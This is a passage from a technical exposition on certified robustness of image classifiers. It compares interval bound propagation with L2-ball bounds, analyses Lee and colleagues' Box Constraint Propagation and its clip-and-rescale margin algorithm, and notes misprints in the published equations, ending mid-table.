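For the small matrix, the direct rule gives each neuron a radius of $0.5\sqrt5 \approx 1.12$ instead of 1.5. The smallest margin over the resulting box is −1.24 for both Classifiers A and B, which is still slightly worse than the ball's −1.12.

### Rotation widens a box

A ball keeps its shape under rotation, but a box does not. The matrix

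$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

rotates the plane by 45 degrees. Each row of $|R|$ sums to $\sqrt2$, so a square box becomes $\sqrt2$ times as wide. The new box is the smallest upright square around the tilted one. This loss is known as the wrapping effect, and Morawiecki, Spurek and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, illustrate it with the same rotation.

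If ten layers each rotate by 45 degrees, with biases that keep every activation positive, a disc of radius 1 remains a disc of radius 1. The ball bound is exact because the spectral norm of $R$ is 1. The box widens by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at each layer and ends up $\sqrt2^{\,10} = 32$ times as wide. Computing the first layer's box directly from the disc avoids one of these enlargements and reduces the factor to 22.6. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds grow exponentially in this way under orthogonal maps.

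The effect is stronger in wide layers. An orthogonal matrix for 1,024 neurons can have entries that are all 1/32 or −1/32, and a single layer with this matrix widens a box by a factor of 32.

Compression causes similar growth. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) analyses a linear network that projects high-dimensional data onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace and then maps it back. The network perfectly reproduces data that lie in that subspace, but IBP widens the box by a factor of about $0.64k$ on average. For $k = 100$, that factor is 64, and even the smallest box around the true outputs is about 8 times as wide as the input box. A ball bound would not grow, because neither step can lengthen a vector.

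Box bounds are tighter than ball bounds when the weight matrices stretch along the neuron axes. In the earlier example with two diagonal matrices, the ball bound was 100 times too wide, but the box radii go from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and back to (1, 1), which is exact.

### Dead neurons

The ReLU rule has three cases, depending on the interval of the neuron's input:

| Input to the ReLU | New midpoint | New radius |
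|---|---|---|
| Never positive ($\hat\mu + \hat r \le 0$) | 0 | 0 |
| Either sign | $(\hat\mu + \hat r)/2$ | $(\hat\mu + \hat r)/2$ |
| Never negative ($\hat\mu - \hat r \ge 0$) | $\hat\mu$ | $\hat r$ |

A box has its clearest advantage over a ball in the first case. For the earlier neuron with input −4, the ball included impossible negative outputs, so the certificate failed. The box gives the interval from −5.5 to −2.5 before the ReLU and exactly 0 after it. The smallest margin is then 1, its true value, so the certificate succeeds.

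A radius of zero also helps in later layers, because a dead neuron adds nothing to the sum $|W|\,r$, as if its outgoing weights were zero for this image. A global Lipschitz constant has to include those weights. For this reason, Huang and colleagues describe the box as the source of local information in Lee and colleagues' method.

How much this helps depends on how the network was trained. Müller and colleagues used boxes to classify the ReLUs of CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity perturbations of 2/255. In a network trained with IBP, 73.2% of the neurons were dead throughout the perturbation set and 1.2% were unstable. In an adversarially trained network, 63.5% of the neurons were off at a given input, but they could show only 19.3% to be dead and classified 65.5% as unstable. Some of the neurons classified as unstable may actually be dead, since the boxes were loose.

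### How boxes grow in trained networks

If all radii in a layer are equal, each radius after the next affine map is that common radius times the L1 norm of the corresponding weight row. Müller and colleagues measured these norms in seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks. With adversarial training, the mean norm was 4.6 in the first layer and 40.1 in the last. Multiplying the means for all seven layers gives a growth factor of about 350 million, before any reduction by the ReLUs.

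After IBP training, the mean was 0.6 in the first layer and 97.2 in the last. The product of the means is still about 19 million, so small weights alone cannot keep the boxes narrow. Dead neurons probably account for much of the difference, because their weight rows count towards the means but add nothing to the size of the box.

Dead neurons also make growth depend on the size of the input box. For a very small box, the ReLU layer multiplies the average radius by the share of neurons that are on. A larger box can turn dead neurons into unstable ones, which add to the average radius. Müller and colleagues proved that if negative midpoints are more common than positive ones of the same magnitude, the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the input radius.

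For example, let the midpoints range from −1 to 1, with three quarters spread evenly over the negative half and one quarter over the positive half. Their formula for an input radius $\delta$ gives an average output radius of

$$0.25\,\delta + 0.125\,\delta^2 .$$

Doubling $\delta$ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the output radius by 2.4. Looseness therefore falls quickly when the perturbation set shrinks.

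Their training method, SABR, uses this. It runs an attack, places a smaller box near the adversarial input it finds, and applies IBP to that box alone. The result is not a sound bound for the full perturbation set, so a separate verifier has to certify the trained network.

### Why IBP training tightens the box

Training with IBP can make its boxes nearly exact for certification. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP's upper bounds on the error rate with those from a much slower solver, which is exact when it finishes in time. On MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, the bounds were 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where they were 55.88% and 49.98%.

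Reaching this state takes care. Gowal and colleagues start with ordinary training and gradually increase both the perturbation radius and the weight of the IBP loss. In one CIFAR-10 run by Morawiecki and colleagues, the IBP-proved error stayed at 100% for more than 100 passes through the data, although the ordinary error fell quickly. Adding a penalty on the widths of the hidden boxes made the proved error fall steadily.

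Mao and colleagues explain the tightening by studying networks without ReLUs. For two linear layers and an input box of radius $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, the smallest possible output box and the IBP box have radii

$$|W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. In the first expression, positive and negative terms can cancel before the absolute value is taken. In the second they cannot. For two rotations by 45 degrees, the top left entry of the product is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$, but IBP computes $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$.

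They call a network propagation invariant if the two boxes agree for every input box. For two linear layers, this holds exactly when the terms summed in each entry of $W_2W_1$ all have the same sign, apart from zeros. Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary. The condition is still very restrictive. If the matrices and their product have no zero entries and the product is $d$ by $d$, the signs in one row and one column of the product determine the rest of its signs. For $d = 100$, only 199 of the 10,000 signs are free.

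Tightness is the radius of the smallest box divided by the radius of the IBP box, and it is below 1 for networks that are not propagation invariant. With random Gaussian weights and a hidden layer of width $d$, the expected tightness is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$, or 0.056 for $d = 500$. It also falls exponentially with depth. Before training, the IBP box for a six-layer linear network with hidden widths of at least 500 is on average more than 5,000 times as wide as the smallest box. Under further assumptions about the weights and their gradients, Mao and colleagues proved that the extra gradient from the IBP loss increases tightness.

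For ReLU networks, they measured tightness for very small perturbations, where no neuron changes state. Their CIFAR-10 results show how strongly it depends on training:

| Training method | Radius | Tightness | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
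| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

IBP-R is adversarial training with a small penalty based on IBP, and its accuracies come from earlier work. Higher tightness goes with lower accuracy at both radii, as expected from the restriction on signs, and with lower certified accuracy at 2/255. However, the certified figures come from verifiers far more precise than a box. When Müller and colleagues trained with smaller and smaller boxes, the share of images that a box alone could certify fell quickly. A method whose certificate depends on the box therefore has more to gain from tightness than these figures suggest.

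### What carries over to L2 perturbations

This theory mostly concerns L-infinity perturbations, as does most recent work on IBP. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines IBP for an L-infinity ball. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls IBP the method of choice for computing bounds during certified training, because it is easy to optimise despite being relatively loose.

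IBP can give loose bounds for an L2 ball even when the network is propagation invariant. Suppose the first layer passes on two inputs unchanged and the second adds them. All weights are non-negative, so the network is propagation invariant, and IBP gives the exact bound of $2\varepsilon$ on how much an L-infinity perturbation can change the sum. An L2 perturbation can change it by at most $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, but IBP still gives $2\varepsilon$, even when it computes the first layer's bounds directly from the ball.

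In general, let a second-layer neuron in a linear network have weights $a_k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight rows of the first layer. The exact radius and the IBP radius are

$$\varepsilon\,\Big\|\sum_k a_k w_k\Big\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\sum_k |a_k|\,\|w_k\|_2 .$$

By the triangle inequality, the two are equal only if all the nonzero vectors $a_kw_k$ point in the same direction. Every first-layer neuron that feeds the second-layer neuron would then have to measure the same feature of the input, up to scale and sign. If the second-layer neuron combines 100 perpendicular features with equal weight, its IBP interval is 10 times too wide. Training can remove this looseness only by making the first-layer neurons redundant, which is a much stronger restriction than the sign condition for L-infinity perturbations.

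## Intersecting the two bounds layer by layer

Box Constraint Propagation (BCP), the method of Lee and colleagues, propagates a ball alongside the box. At every layer, it computes a second box from the ball, using the row-norm rule that IBP can apply only to the first layer, and keeps the intersection of the two boxes.

### Why the overlap is an outer bound

If $A$ and $B$ are outer bounds on a layer's reachable set $S$, then $S \subseteq A$ and $S \subseteq B$, so $S \subseteq A \cap B$.

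The proof holds for $A$ and $B$ of any shape, computed by any method. Their intersection is never empty, because it contains the activations of the unperturbed input. It is also a subset of each bound, so the smallest margin over the intersection is at least as large as the smallest margin over $A$ or $B$ alone.

The intersection of two boxes is another box, and finding it takes two comparisons per neuron. The intersection of a ball and a box has both flat and curved sides, so it is neither a ball nor a box, and there is no simple rule for passing it through a layer. BCP therefore intersects only boxes with boxes in the hidden layers. It intersects the ball with the box once, in the penultimate layer, where the only remaining step is to minimise each margin.

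### The recursion

BCP starts with the ball of radius $\rho_0 = \varepsilon$ around $x$ and the box with radius $\varepsilon$ in every input coordinate. Suppose it has reached layer $k-1$ with a ball of radius $\rho_{k-1}$ around $z_{k-1}$ and a box with midpoints $\mu_{k-1}$ and radii $r_{k-1}$. BCP then handles layer $k$ in five steps.

1. Draw a box from the ball. Let $a_k = W_kz_{k-1} + b_k$ be the neurons' inputs for the unperturbed image. For neuron $i$, with weight row $w_i$, the limits are $a_{k,i} \pm \rho_{k-1}\|w_i\|_2$.
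2. Draw a box from the previous box by interval arithmetic, with midpoints $\hat\mu_k = W_k\mu_{k-1} + b_k$ and radii $\hat r_k = |W_k|\,r_{k-1}$.
3. Keep the smaller upper limit and the larger lower limit for each neuron:

$$u_{k,i} = \min\big(a_{k,i} + \rho_{k-1}\|w_i\|_2,\;\; \hat\mu_{k,i} + \hat r_{k,i}\big),$$

$$l_{k,i} = \max\big(a_{k,i} - \rho_{k-1}\|w_i\|_2,\;\; \hat\mu_{k,i} - \hat r_{k,i}\big).$$

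4. Apply the ReLU to both limits, as in IBP, which gives the new midpoints $\mu_k$ and radii $r_k$.
5. Update the ball. Its centre becomes $z_k = \max(0, a_k)$ and its radius becomes $\rho_k = \|W_k\|_2\,\rho_{k-1}$.

The limits in step 1 come from the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as the direct rule for the first layer, with $\rho_{k-1}$ in place of $\varepsilon$. They give the smallest box containing the ellipsoid that the layer maps the ball to. If the previous layer's ball and box both contain its reachable set, then both new boxes, their intersection and the new ball contain the next layer's reachable set. By induction, every layer's box is sound.

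Interval arithmetic applied to a smaller box gives a smaller box, so BCP's box is no wider than IBP's in any layer. For L2 perturbations, the box computed from the ball is at least as tight as the interval box for every neuron in the first layer, so the oversized input box has no effect.

Lee, Lee and Park (2020), in *Supplementary Material for Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, treat the ReLU as a separate layer and draw a box from the ball there too, with radius $\rho_k$ for every neuron. This extra box doesn't change the bounds. A row's norm is never larger than the spectral norm of the whole matrix, so step 3 has already confined the neuron's input to within $\rho_k$ of $a_{k,i}$, and the ReLU doesn't move two numbers further apart. The gain at the ReLU comes from the interval rule, which cuts off the negative values that the ball would allow.

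The row norms are exact and need no iteration, but $\rho_{k-1}$ is a product of estimated spectral norms. From the second layer on, an underestimate can make both the box and the ball too small, so the box does not protect against power iteration errors. Lee and colleagues run one round of power iteration per batch during training and iterate to convergence before certifying.

### A neuron with 100 weights

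Suppose a neuron has 100 incoming weights, all equal to 1, and the previous layer's ball has radius $\rho = 1$. The row norm is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the ball gives the neuron's input a radius of 10. If every incoming radius is 1, interval arithmetic gives 100. The ball's bound is ten times tighter because the ball allows one input to move by 1, or all 100 to move by 0.1, but not all 100 to move by 1.

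Now suppose that 95 of the 100 inputs come from dead neurons. Their radii are zero, so the interval radius falls to 5. The row norm still includes all 100 weights, so the ball's radius stays at 10, and BCP uses the smaller radius, 5. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of live inputs, each with radius 1 and an interval centred on its unperturbed value.

| Live inputs | Radius from the ball | Radius from interval arithmetic | Radius kept by BCP | Exact radius over ball and box together |
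|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |

The last column is smaller because it uses the box and the ball together. With five live inputs, the box keeps the other 95 fixed, and the ball limits the five to a combined distance of at most 1, so their sum can change by at most $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. BCP doesn't obtain this bound because it maps the ball and the box through the layer separately and then intersects the results. An exact answer would require solving a small optimisation problem for every hidden neuron. BCP solves such problems only for the margins, and there are only nine of these per image on a ten-class dataset.

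When the box is centred on the unperturbed activations, the ball gives the narrower interval if

$$\rho\,\|w\|_2 < \sum_i |w_i|\,r_i ,$$

and interval arithmetic gives the narrower one if the inequality points the other way. With 100 unit weights and $\rho = 1$, interval arithmetic is better when the incoming radii add up to less than 10. Five live inputs of radius 1 satisfy this, and so do 100 live inputs of radius 0.09, so dead neurons are not the only way to make the box useful.

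The ReLU usually shifts the midpoints of the box away from the unperturbed activations. The two limits then need separate conditions. The ball gives the smaller upper limit if

$$\rho\,\|w\|_2 < \sum_i |w_i|\,r_i + w\cdot(\mu - z),$$

and the larger lower limit if the same inequality holds with a minus sign before the last term. One limit can come from the ball and the other from the box. For example, suppose that four neurons each have an input of −0.2 for the unperturbed image and an interval from −1.2 to 0.8. After the ReLU, their outputs lie between 0 and 0.8, while the ball is centred at 0. Let its radius be 1, and let the next neuron add the four outputs. The ball limits the sum to between −2 and 2, and the box to between 0 and 3.2. BCP keeps the interval from 0 to 2, which is narrower than either.

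Each rule gives exact limits for the set it starts from. When one set contains the other, the rule for the inner set is therefore at least as good for every neuron of the next layer, whatever the weights. This is the row-norm rule if the ball is inside the box, and interval arithmetic if the box is inside the ball. When neither set contains the other, the better rule varies from neuron to neuron, and BCP computes both.

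### What the two boxes repair in each other

BCP gives exact bounds in both earlier examples, the one with a loose ball and the one with a loose box. In the second layer of the network with two diagonal matrices, the ball gives radii (1, 100) and interval arithmetic gives (1, 1). BCP keeps (1, 1), the true values, although its ball has grown to a radius of 100.

In the network with ten 45-degree rotations, every weight row has norm 1 and the ball's radius stays at 1, so step 1 brings the box back to radius 1 at each layer. BCP's final box is therefore as wide as the disc, while IBP's is at least 22.6 times as wide.

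These repairs depend on the order of the layers. Put two rotations that cancel each other between the two diagonal matrices, with biases that keep every activation positive. The four layers together still leave the original disc of radius 1 unchanged apart from its position, but BCP no longer finds this:

| After | True radii of the box | Ball radius | BCP's box radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching by (10, 0.1) | (10, 0.1) | 10 | (10, 0.1) |
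| Rotating by 45 degrees | (7.07, 7.07) | 10 | (7.14, 7.14) |
| Rotating back | (10, 0.1) | 10 | (10, 10) |
| Stretching by (0.1, 10) | (1, 1) | 100 | (1, 100) |

After the first rotation, the reachable set is a thin diagonal ellipse. A box captures only that each coordinate varies by about 7, and a ball captures only the length of the longest half-axis. Neither captures that the coordinates vary together, so rotating back cannot recover the thin ellipse. Intersecting the box and the ball still leaves the points outside the ellipse that lie in both.

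This limits BCP in ordinary networks, whose layers both mix and stretch. It also explains why BCP has to intersect the box and the ball at every layer. Running IBP and the L2 ball separately and intersecting them only at the end would be much weaker, although a reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper described the key idea as simply combining the two. In the network of ten rotations, IBP's final box contains the whole ball, so intersecting them there would remove nothing from the ball.

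### Information flows one way

BCP uses the ball to tighten the box, but not the other way around. Step 5 uses only the previous radius and the spectral norm, and Lee and colleagues note in their illustration of the method that the ball propagates independently.

If the 100-weight neuron is the only one in its layer, the weight matrix has a single row and its spectral norm is 10. The new ball therefore has radius 10, even when 95 inputs are dead and BCP's own box has radius 5. The next layer computes its row-norm box from this ball, as if all 100 inputs could still vary. Only interval arithmetic accounts for the dead neurons, and it is also the rule that loses the most precision when a layer mixes its inputs.

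BCP could sometimes use the box to shrink the ball, with almost no extra computation. The box lies inside the ball centred at $z_k$ that reaches the box's furthest corner, so BCP could replace $\rho_k$ with the distance from $z_k$ to that corner whenever this is smaller. After the two diagonal layers, this would reduce the radius from 100 to $\sqrt2$. It would help less often in wide layers, because the corner distance grows with the square root of the number of live neurons. With 512 live neurons, each with a centred interval of radius 0.5, the distance is 11.3.

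Because the box does not affect the ball, the radius $\rho_k$ depends only on the weights and $\varepsilon$. It can therefore be computed once for all images, and only the box needs recomputing for each one. This independence is also Huang and colleagues' main criticism of BCP. They describe the improvement as limited because the ball still uses the global Lipschitz constant. Their own method removes dead neurons from the weight matrices before computing the spectral norms, which lets the box shrink the ball.

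### Convolutional and residual layers

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of the image, so the rows of its weight matrix for one output channel contain the same weights in different places. One norm per filter therefore replaces thousands of row norms. At the edges of the image, the true row norm is smaller because part of the filter covers padding zeros, but the filter's full norm is still a valid upper bound. Interval arithmetic takes two convolutions, one of the midpoints with the filter and one of the radii with the filter's absolute values. Lee and colleagues also treat average pooling and normalisation as linear layers, so the same rules apply to them.

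The L1 norm of a row of $n$ weights can be up to $\sqrt n$ times its L2 norm, so interval arithmetic is riskier in layers with more weights per neuron. In one of Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, this ratio is at most 5.2 in the first layer. It can reach 22.6 in the second layer, which has 512 weights per neuron, and 64 in the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096. A single layer with a large ratio could make an IBP box useless, but BCP can use the ball instead.

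In a residual layer, two branches process the same activations and the layer adds their outputs. Often one branch passes the activations on unchanged. BCP sends the ball and the box through each branch separately, then adds the two centres, the two ball radii, the two sets of midpoints and the two sets of box radii:

$$\rho = \rho^{(1)} + \rho^{(2)}, \qquad r = r^{(1)} + r^{(2)} .$$

If two vectors move by at most r₁ and r₂, their sum moves by at most r₁ + r₂ by the triangle inequality, so adding the ball radii gives a sound bound. The same argument applies to the box in each coordinate.

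Adding the branches' bounds treats the branches as if they could vary independently, although they share an input. If one branch outputs $x$ and the other outputs $-\tfrac12x$, the layer halves every perturbation, but the rule multiplies both bounds by 1.5, three times the true factor. Intersecting the ball and the box doesn't help, because both are too large by the same factor. The rule does let BCP handle residual networks, and Lee and colleagues used it to train a wide residual network on CIFAR-10.

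### Other perturbation norms

BCP needs only a ball and a box that contain the perturbation set, so changing the perturbation norm changes only the starting sets. The Lp norm of a vector is the $p$-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power $p$, which gives the L2 norm for $p = 2$. For a set of inputs within Lp distance $\varepsilon$ of an input with $N$ values, Lee and colleagues start the ball at radius

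$$\varepsilon' = N^{\,1/2 - 1/\max(p,2)}\,\varepsilon .$$

The box keeps a radius of $\varepsilon$, because no single value can change by more than that under any Lp norm.

For $p \le 2$ the exponent is zero and the ball's radius is $\varepsilon$, the same as for an L2 perturbation. BCP's L1 certificate is therefore identical to its L2 certificate at the same radius, even though the L1 perturbation set is smaller. If a first-layer neuron has 27 equal weights, an L1 perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change its input by at most $\varepsilon$ times one weight, but BCP allows a change 5.2 times as large.

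For $p > 2$, the radius of the starting ball grows with the number of input values, $N$. On CIFAR-10, where $N = 3{,}072$, the radius is $7.4\varepsilon$ for $p = 4$ and $55.4\varepsilon$ for L-infinity. Code from Lee and colleagues, as quoted by a reviewer, agrees with the formula. It sets the radius to $\varepsilon$ and multiplies it by $\sqrt{N}$ for L-infinity.

Under L-infinity perturbations, interval arithmetic gives the tighter box in the first layer, the reverse of the L2 case. The ball gives a neuron a radius of $\sqrt N\,\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2$, while interval arithmetic gives $\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$, which is exact and never larger. With 27 weights per neuron, the interval radius is at least 10.7 times smaller. The ball can give the tighter box in a later layer only if interval arithmetic loses this advantage in the layers between. That can happen in an untrained network, but training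 against the bound tightens the interval box, so the ball probably has little effect by the end of training. BCP then computes nearly the same box as IBP, and Lee and colleagues call it a generalised version of IBP for this norm.

Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They trained the network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10 nine times with each method, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

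| Method | Median accuracy (%) | Median PGD accuracy (%) | Median certified accuracy (%) | Range of certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | 36.50 | 27.82 | 24.20 | 22.01–25.45 |
| IBP | 35.81 | 27.30 | 23.68 | 21.18–26.68 |

The medians differ by less than one percentage point, and BCP's range of certified accuracy lies entirely inside IBP's, so the ball brings no clear benefit here. Both medians are below the 31.56% that Gowal and colleagues certified with IBP at the same radius, so neither is the best result that interval bounds can achieve.

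### A misprint in the published recursion

The intersection of two boxes has the minimum of their upper limits and the maximum of their lower limits. Equation (8) in the paper by Lee and colleagues swaps the minimum and maximum, which gives the smallest box containing both, although the sentence introducing the equation uses an intersection sign. For the four-input neuron above, with intervals from −2 to 2 and from 0 to 3.2, the printed formula gives −2 to 3.2 instead of 0 to 2.

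The printed formula is still sound, because a box that contains two outer bounds is itself an outer bound. An implementation that followed it would not issue false certificates as a result, but it would lose the benefit of intersecting the bounds. For the neuron with 100 weights, the formula gives a radius of 100 when every input is live and 10 when 95 are dead, which is the larger of the two radii in each case. By induction, the formula's box is at least as wide as IBP's in every layer.

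Huang and colleagues, who build on BCP, restate the rule with the minimum for the upper limit and the maximum for the lower limit. The supplement by Lee and colleagues extends the two separate boxes to more layer types but does not repeat or correct the equation that combines them. The official code repository of Lee, Lee and Park describes the additional box constraint as giving a tighter outer bound, which is consistent with an intersection but too general to confirm one.

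The L-infinity results are better evidence of what the experiments computed. Under the printed formula, the first layer would have kept the ball's box, which is at least 10.7 times as wide as IBP's. IBP would compute a box that wide for a perturbation of about 85/255, a third of the full pixel range. BCP matched IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255, which a network trained with such loose bounds could hardly have done. The experiments therefore almost certainly used the intersection, and the error is only in the printed equation.

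## Finding the worst logit over the intersection of a ball and a box

BCP reaches the penultimate layer with two outer bounds, a ball and a box. To certify the input, it needs the smallest margin against each wrong class over the points that lie in both. Let $z$ be the unperturbed penultimate activations, $\rho$ the ball's radius, and $l$ and $u$ the lower and upper limits of the box. For a wrong class $m$, let $c = w_y - w_m$ be the correct class's weight row minus the wrong one's, and let $\beta = b_y - b_m$ be the difference between their biases. The problem is

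$$\min_a\; c\cdot a + \beta \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|a - z\|_2 \le \rho, \quad l_i \le a_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i .$$

Over the ball alone, the minimum is $c\cdot z + \beta - \rho\|c\|_2$, and over the box alone it lies at a corner. The minimum over their intersection has no such simple formula. A general convex solver would find it, but Lee and colleagues consider such a solver too computationally demanding to use inside a training loop. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images and 200 classes, so one pass through the data requires solving nearly 20 million of these problems.

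### Why the intersection can certify when neither set does

Suppose the penultimate layer has three neurons with unperturbed activations $z = (0.2, 2, 2)$. The ball has radius 1, the box has lower limits (0, 1, 1), and the margin has $c = (1, 1, 1)$ and $\beta = -2.5$. The upper limits don't matter because only lower activations reduce this margin. The unperturbed margin is $4.2 - 2.5 = 1.7$.

| Point | Activations | Margin | In the ball? | In the box? |
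|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst point of the ball | (−0.377, 1.423, 1.423) | −0.032 | yes | no |
| Worst point of the box | (0, 1, 1) | −0.5 | no | yes |
| Worst point of the intersection | (0, 1.307, 1.307) | 0.114 | yes | yes |

Neither the ball nor the box certifies the input alone, because the better of their two lower bounds on the margin is −0.032. The margin's minimum over the ball is at a point where the first neuron's output is negative, which a ReLU cannot produce. Its minimum over the box is at a point 1.43 from the centre, outside the ball. Over the intersection, the margin is at least 0.114, which certifies the input.

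The box adds little information in this example. The ball alone gives the three activations lower bounds of −0.8, 1 and 1, and the box only raises the first bound to zero.

The minimum over the intersection is strictly higher than both separate minima when the ball's worst point lies outside the box and every worst point of the box lies outside the ball. If the ball's worst point lies inside the box, the box does not improve the bound for that class, and the certificate is the ellipsoidal one from Lipschitz-Margin Training.

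### The clip-and-rescale algorithm

Lee and colleagues solve the problem by starting from the ball's worst point and repairing it:

1. Set $p = z - \rho\,c/\|c\|_2$.
2. If every coordinate of $p$ is within its limits, stop.
3. Clip the point: set each coordinate that has reached or passed a limit to that limit.
4. Clipping brings $p$ closer to the centre. Move the remaining coordinates further from $z$, all by the same factor $\eta$, until $p$ is back on the surface of the ball. Then return to step 2.

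If $I$ is the set of clipped coordinates, the factor is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2 - \sum_{i\in I}(p_i - z_i)^2}{\sum_{i\notin I}(p_i - z_i)^2}} .$$

If no coordinates remain to be rescaled, the algorithm skips step 4 and ends at the worst corner of the box.

In the example, step 1 gives (−0.377, 1.423, 1.423), and step 3 raises the first coordinate to 0, which is 0.2 below its unperturbed value. The other two may then move a combined distance of $\sqrt{1 - 0.04} = 0.980$. They have moved 0.816, so $\eta = 0.980/0.816 = 1.2$. Each of their displacements grows from 0.577 to 0.693, which gives the point (0, 1.307, 1.307).

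The published update needs a correction because it multiplies the remaining coordinates by $\eta$, rather than their displacements from $z$. The two agree only when the centre is at the origin, as Lee and colleagues assume in their proof. As published, the update would give (0, 1.707, 1.707) and a margin of 0.914, well above the true minimum. Such an error could produce false certificates. The formula for $\eta$ and the paper's remark that the new point lies on the ball's surface both show that Lee and colleagues meant the displacements.

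Rescaling can push another coordinate past its limit, which requires another pass. If the second neuron's lower limit were 1.35 instead of 1, the first pass would leave it at 1.307. The second pass would clip it to 1.35 and lower the third neuron to 1.267. The margin would rise only from 0.114 to 0.117.

The algorithm terminates after at most $n$ passes for a layer of $n$ neurons, because each pass clips at least one more coordinate and clipped coordinates stay at their limits. Lee and colleagues state the bound as fewer than $n$ in the paper's proposition, but the proof in their supplement gives at most $n$, and a layer of two neurons can need two passes.

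Stopping early is safe only after a rescaling. The rescaled point is the exact minimiser over a larger set, which keeps the ball but enforces only the limits clipped so far, so its margin is a sound lower bound. After clipping alone, the point lies inside the intersection, so its margin may be higher than the true minimum. In the example, the clipped point (0, 1.423, 1.423) has a margin of 0.345. With a bias of −2.7 instead of −2.5, its margin would still be positive, at 0.145, although the true minimum would be −0.086.

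This matters because Lee and colleagues stop the algorithm early during training. They run 10 passes on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, where they found that one was enough. On Tiny ImageNet, they have only enough memory for one. When they certify the trained networks, they run the algorithm until it converges.

One pass can make most of the correction when many neurons are dead. In the earlier example with 100 unit weights and 95 dead inputs, the ball's worst point moves every neuron by 0.1. The first pass returns the 95 dead neurons to zero and multiplies the other five displacements by 4.47, which gives the exact answer of $\sqrt5$.

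### Reducing the problem to one unknown

A reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper pointed out that a Lagrange multiplier for the ball constraint reduces the problem to a search over one variable, and suggested a modified secant method for that search. The derivation also gives a short proof that clip-and-rescale ends at the optimum.

For any $t > 0$, add the ball constraint to the objective with weight $1/(2t)$:

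$$F_t(a) = c\cdot a + \beta + \frac{1}{2t}\left(\|a - z\|_2^2 - \rho^2\right).$$

Minimising $F_t$ over the box is easy because each coordinate has its own term. Setting the derivative $c_i + (a_i - z_i)/t$ to zero gives $a_i = z_i - tc_i$, and clipping this to the box gives

$$a_i(t) = \min\big(u_i,\; \max(l_i,\; z_i - t c_i)\big).$$

Inside the ball, the added term is zero or negative. Every point $a$ of the intersection therefore satisfies

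$$c\cdot a + \beta \;\ge\; F_t(a) \;\ge\; F_t(a(t)),$$

so $F_t(a(t))$ is a sound lower bound on the margin for any positive $t$. In the example, $t = 0.5$ gives a bound of 0.04, which is enough to certify the input. An inaccurate search for $t$ can therefore make the certificate weaker but not false, provided that the program evaluates $F_t$ correctly.

The bound is exact if $a(t)$ lies on the surface of the ball, because the added term is then zero and $a(t)$ itself belongs to the intersection. Let $d_i$ be the distance from $z_i$ to the limit in the harmful direction, which is $z_i - l_i$ if $c_i$ is positive and $u_i - z_i$ if $c_i$ is negative. Neurons with $c_i = 0$ stay at $z_i$. The optimal $t$ solves

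$$\sum_i \min(t|c_i|,\, d_i)^2 = \rho^2,$$

and the smallest margin is

$$c\cdot z + \beta - \sum_i |c_i|\min(t|c_i|,\, d_i).$$

If the left side of the equation stays below $\rho^2$ however large $t$ becomes, the worst corner of the box lies inside the ball, so it is the solution.

Clip-and-rescale solves this equation. It starts with $t = \rho/\|c\|_2$, and each rescaling multiplies $t$ by $\eta$. Clipping moves a coordinate towards $z$, because $z$ lies in the box, so $\eta$ is at least 1 and $t$ never decreases. A coordinate that passed its limit at a smaller $t$ would therefore still pass it at the final $t$, so it is correct to keep it clipped. The final point thus equals $a(t)$. It lies on the surface of the ball unless every coordinate is at its limit, and it is optimal in either case.

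Lee and colleagues prove the same result by contradiction. They suppose that some nearby point has a lower margin, and that one of its coordinates has not reached the limit to which the algorithm clipped that coordinate. Rotating the point in a suitable plane moves the coordinate to its limit and lowers the margin further. The algorithm's point is therefore a local minimum, and because the problem is convex, it is also a global minimum.

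The one-variable form also shows that the reviewer's suggestion is close to the published algorithm. As a function of $s = t^2$, the left side of the equation is $\sum_i \min(sc_i^2, d_i^2)$, which rises in straight pieces that become less steep. Newton's method extends the current piece to the height $\rho^2$ and continues from the value of $s$ found there, which is exactly what a clip followed by a rescaling does. A secant method would search the same curve but choose the next value of $s$ differently.

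The methods differ mainly in their worst case:

| Method | Work per wrong class with $n$ neurons |
|---|---|
| Ball formula, without the box | proportional to $n$ |
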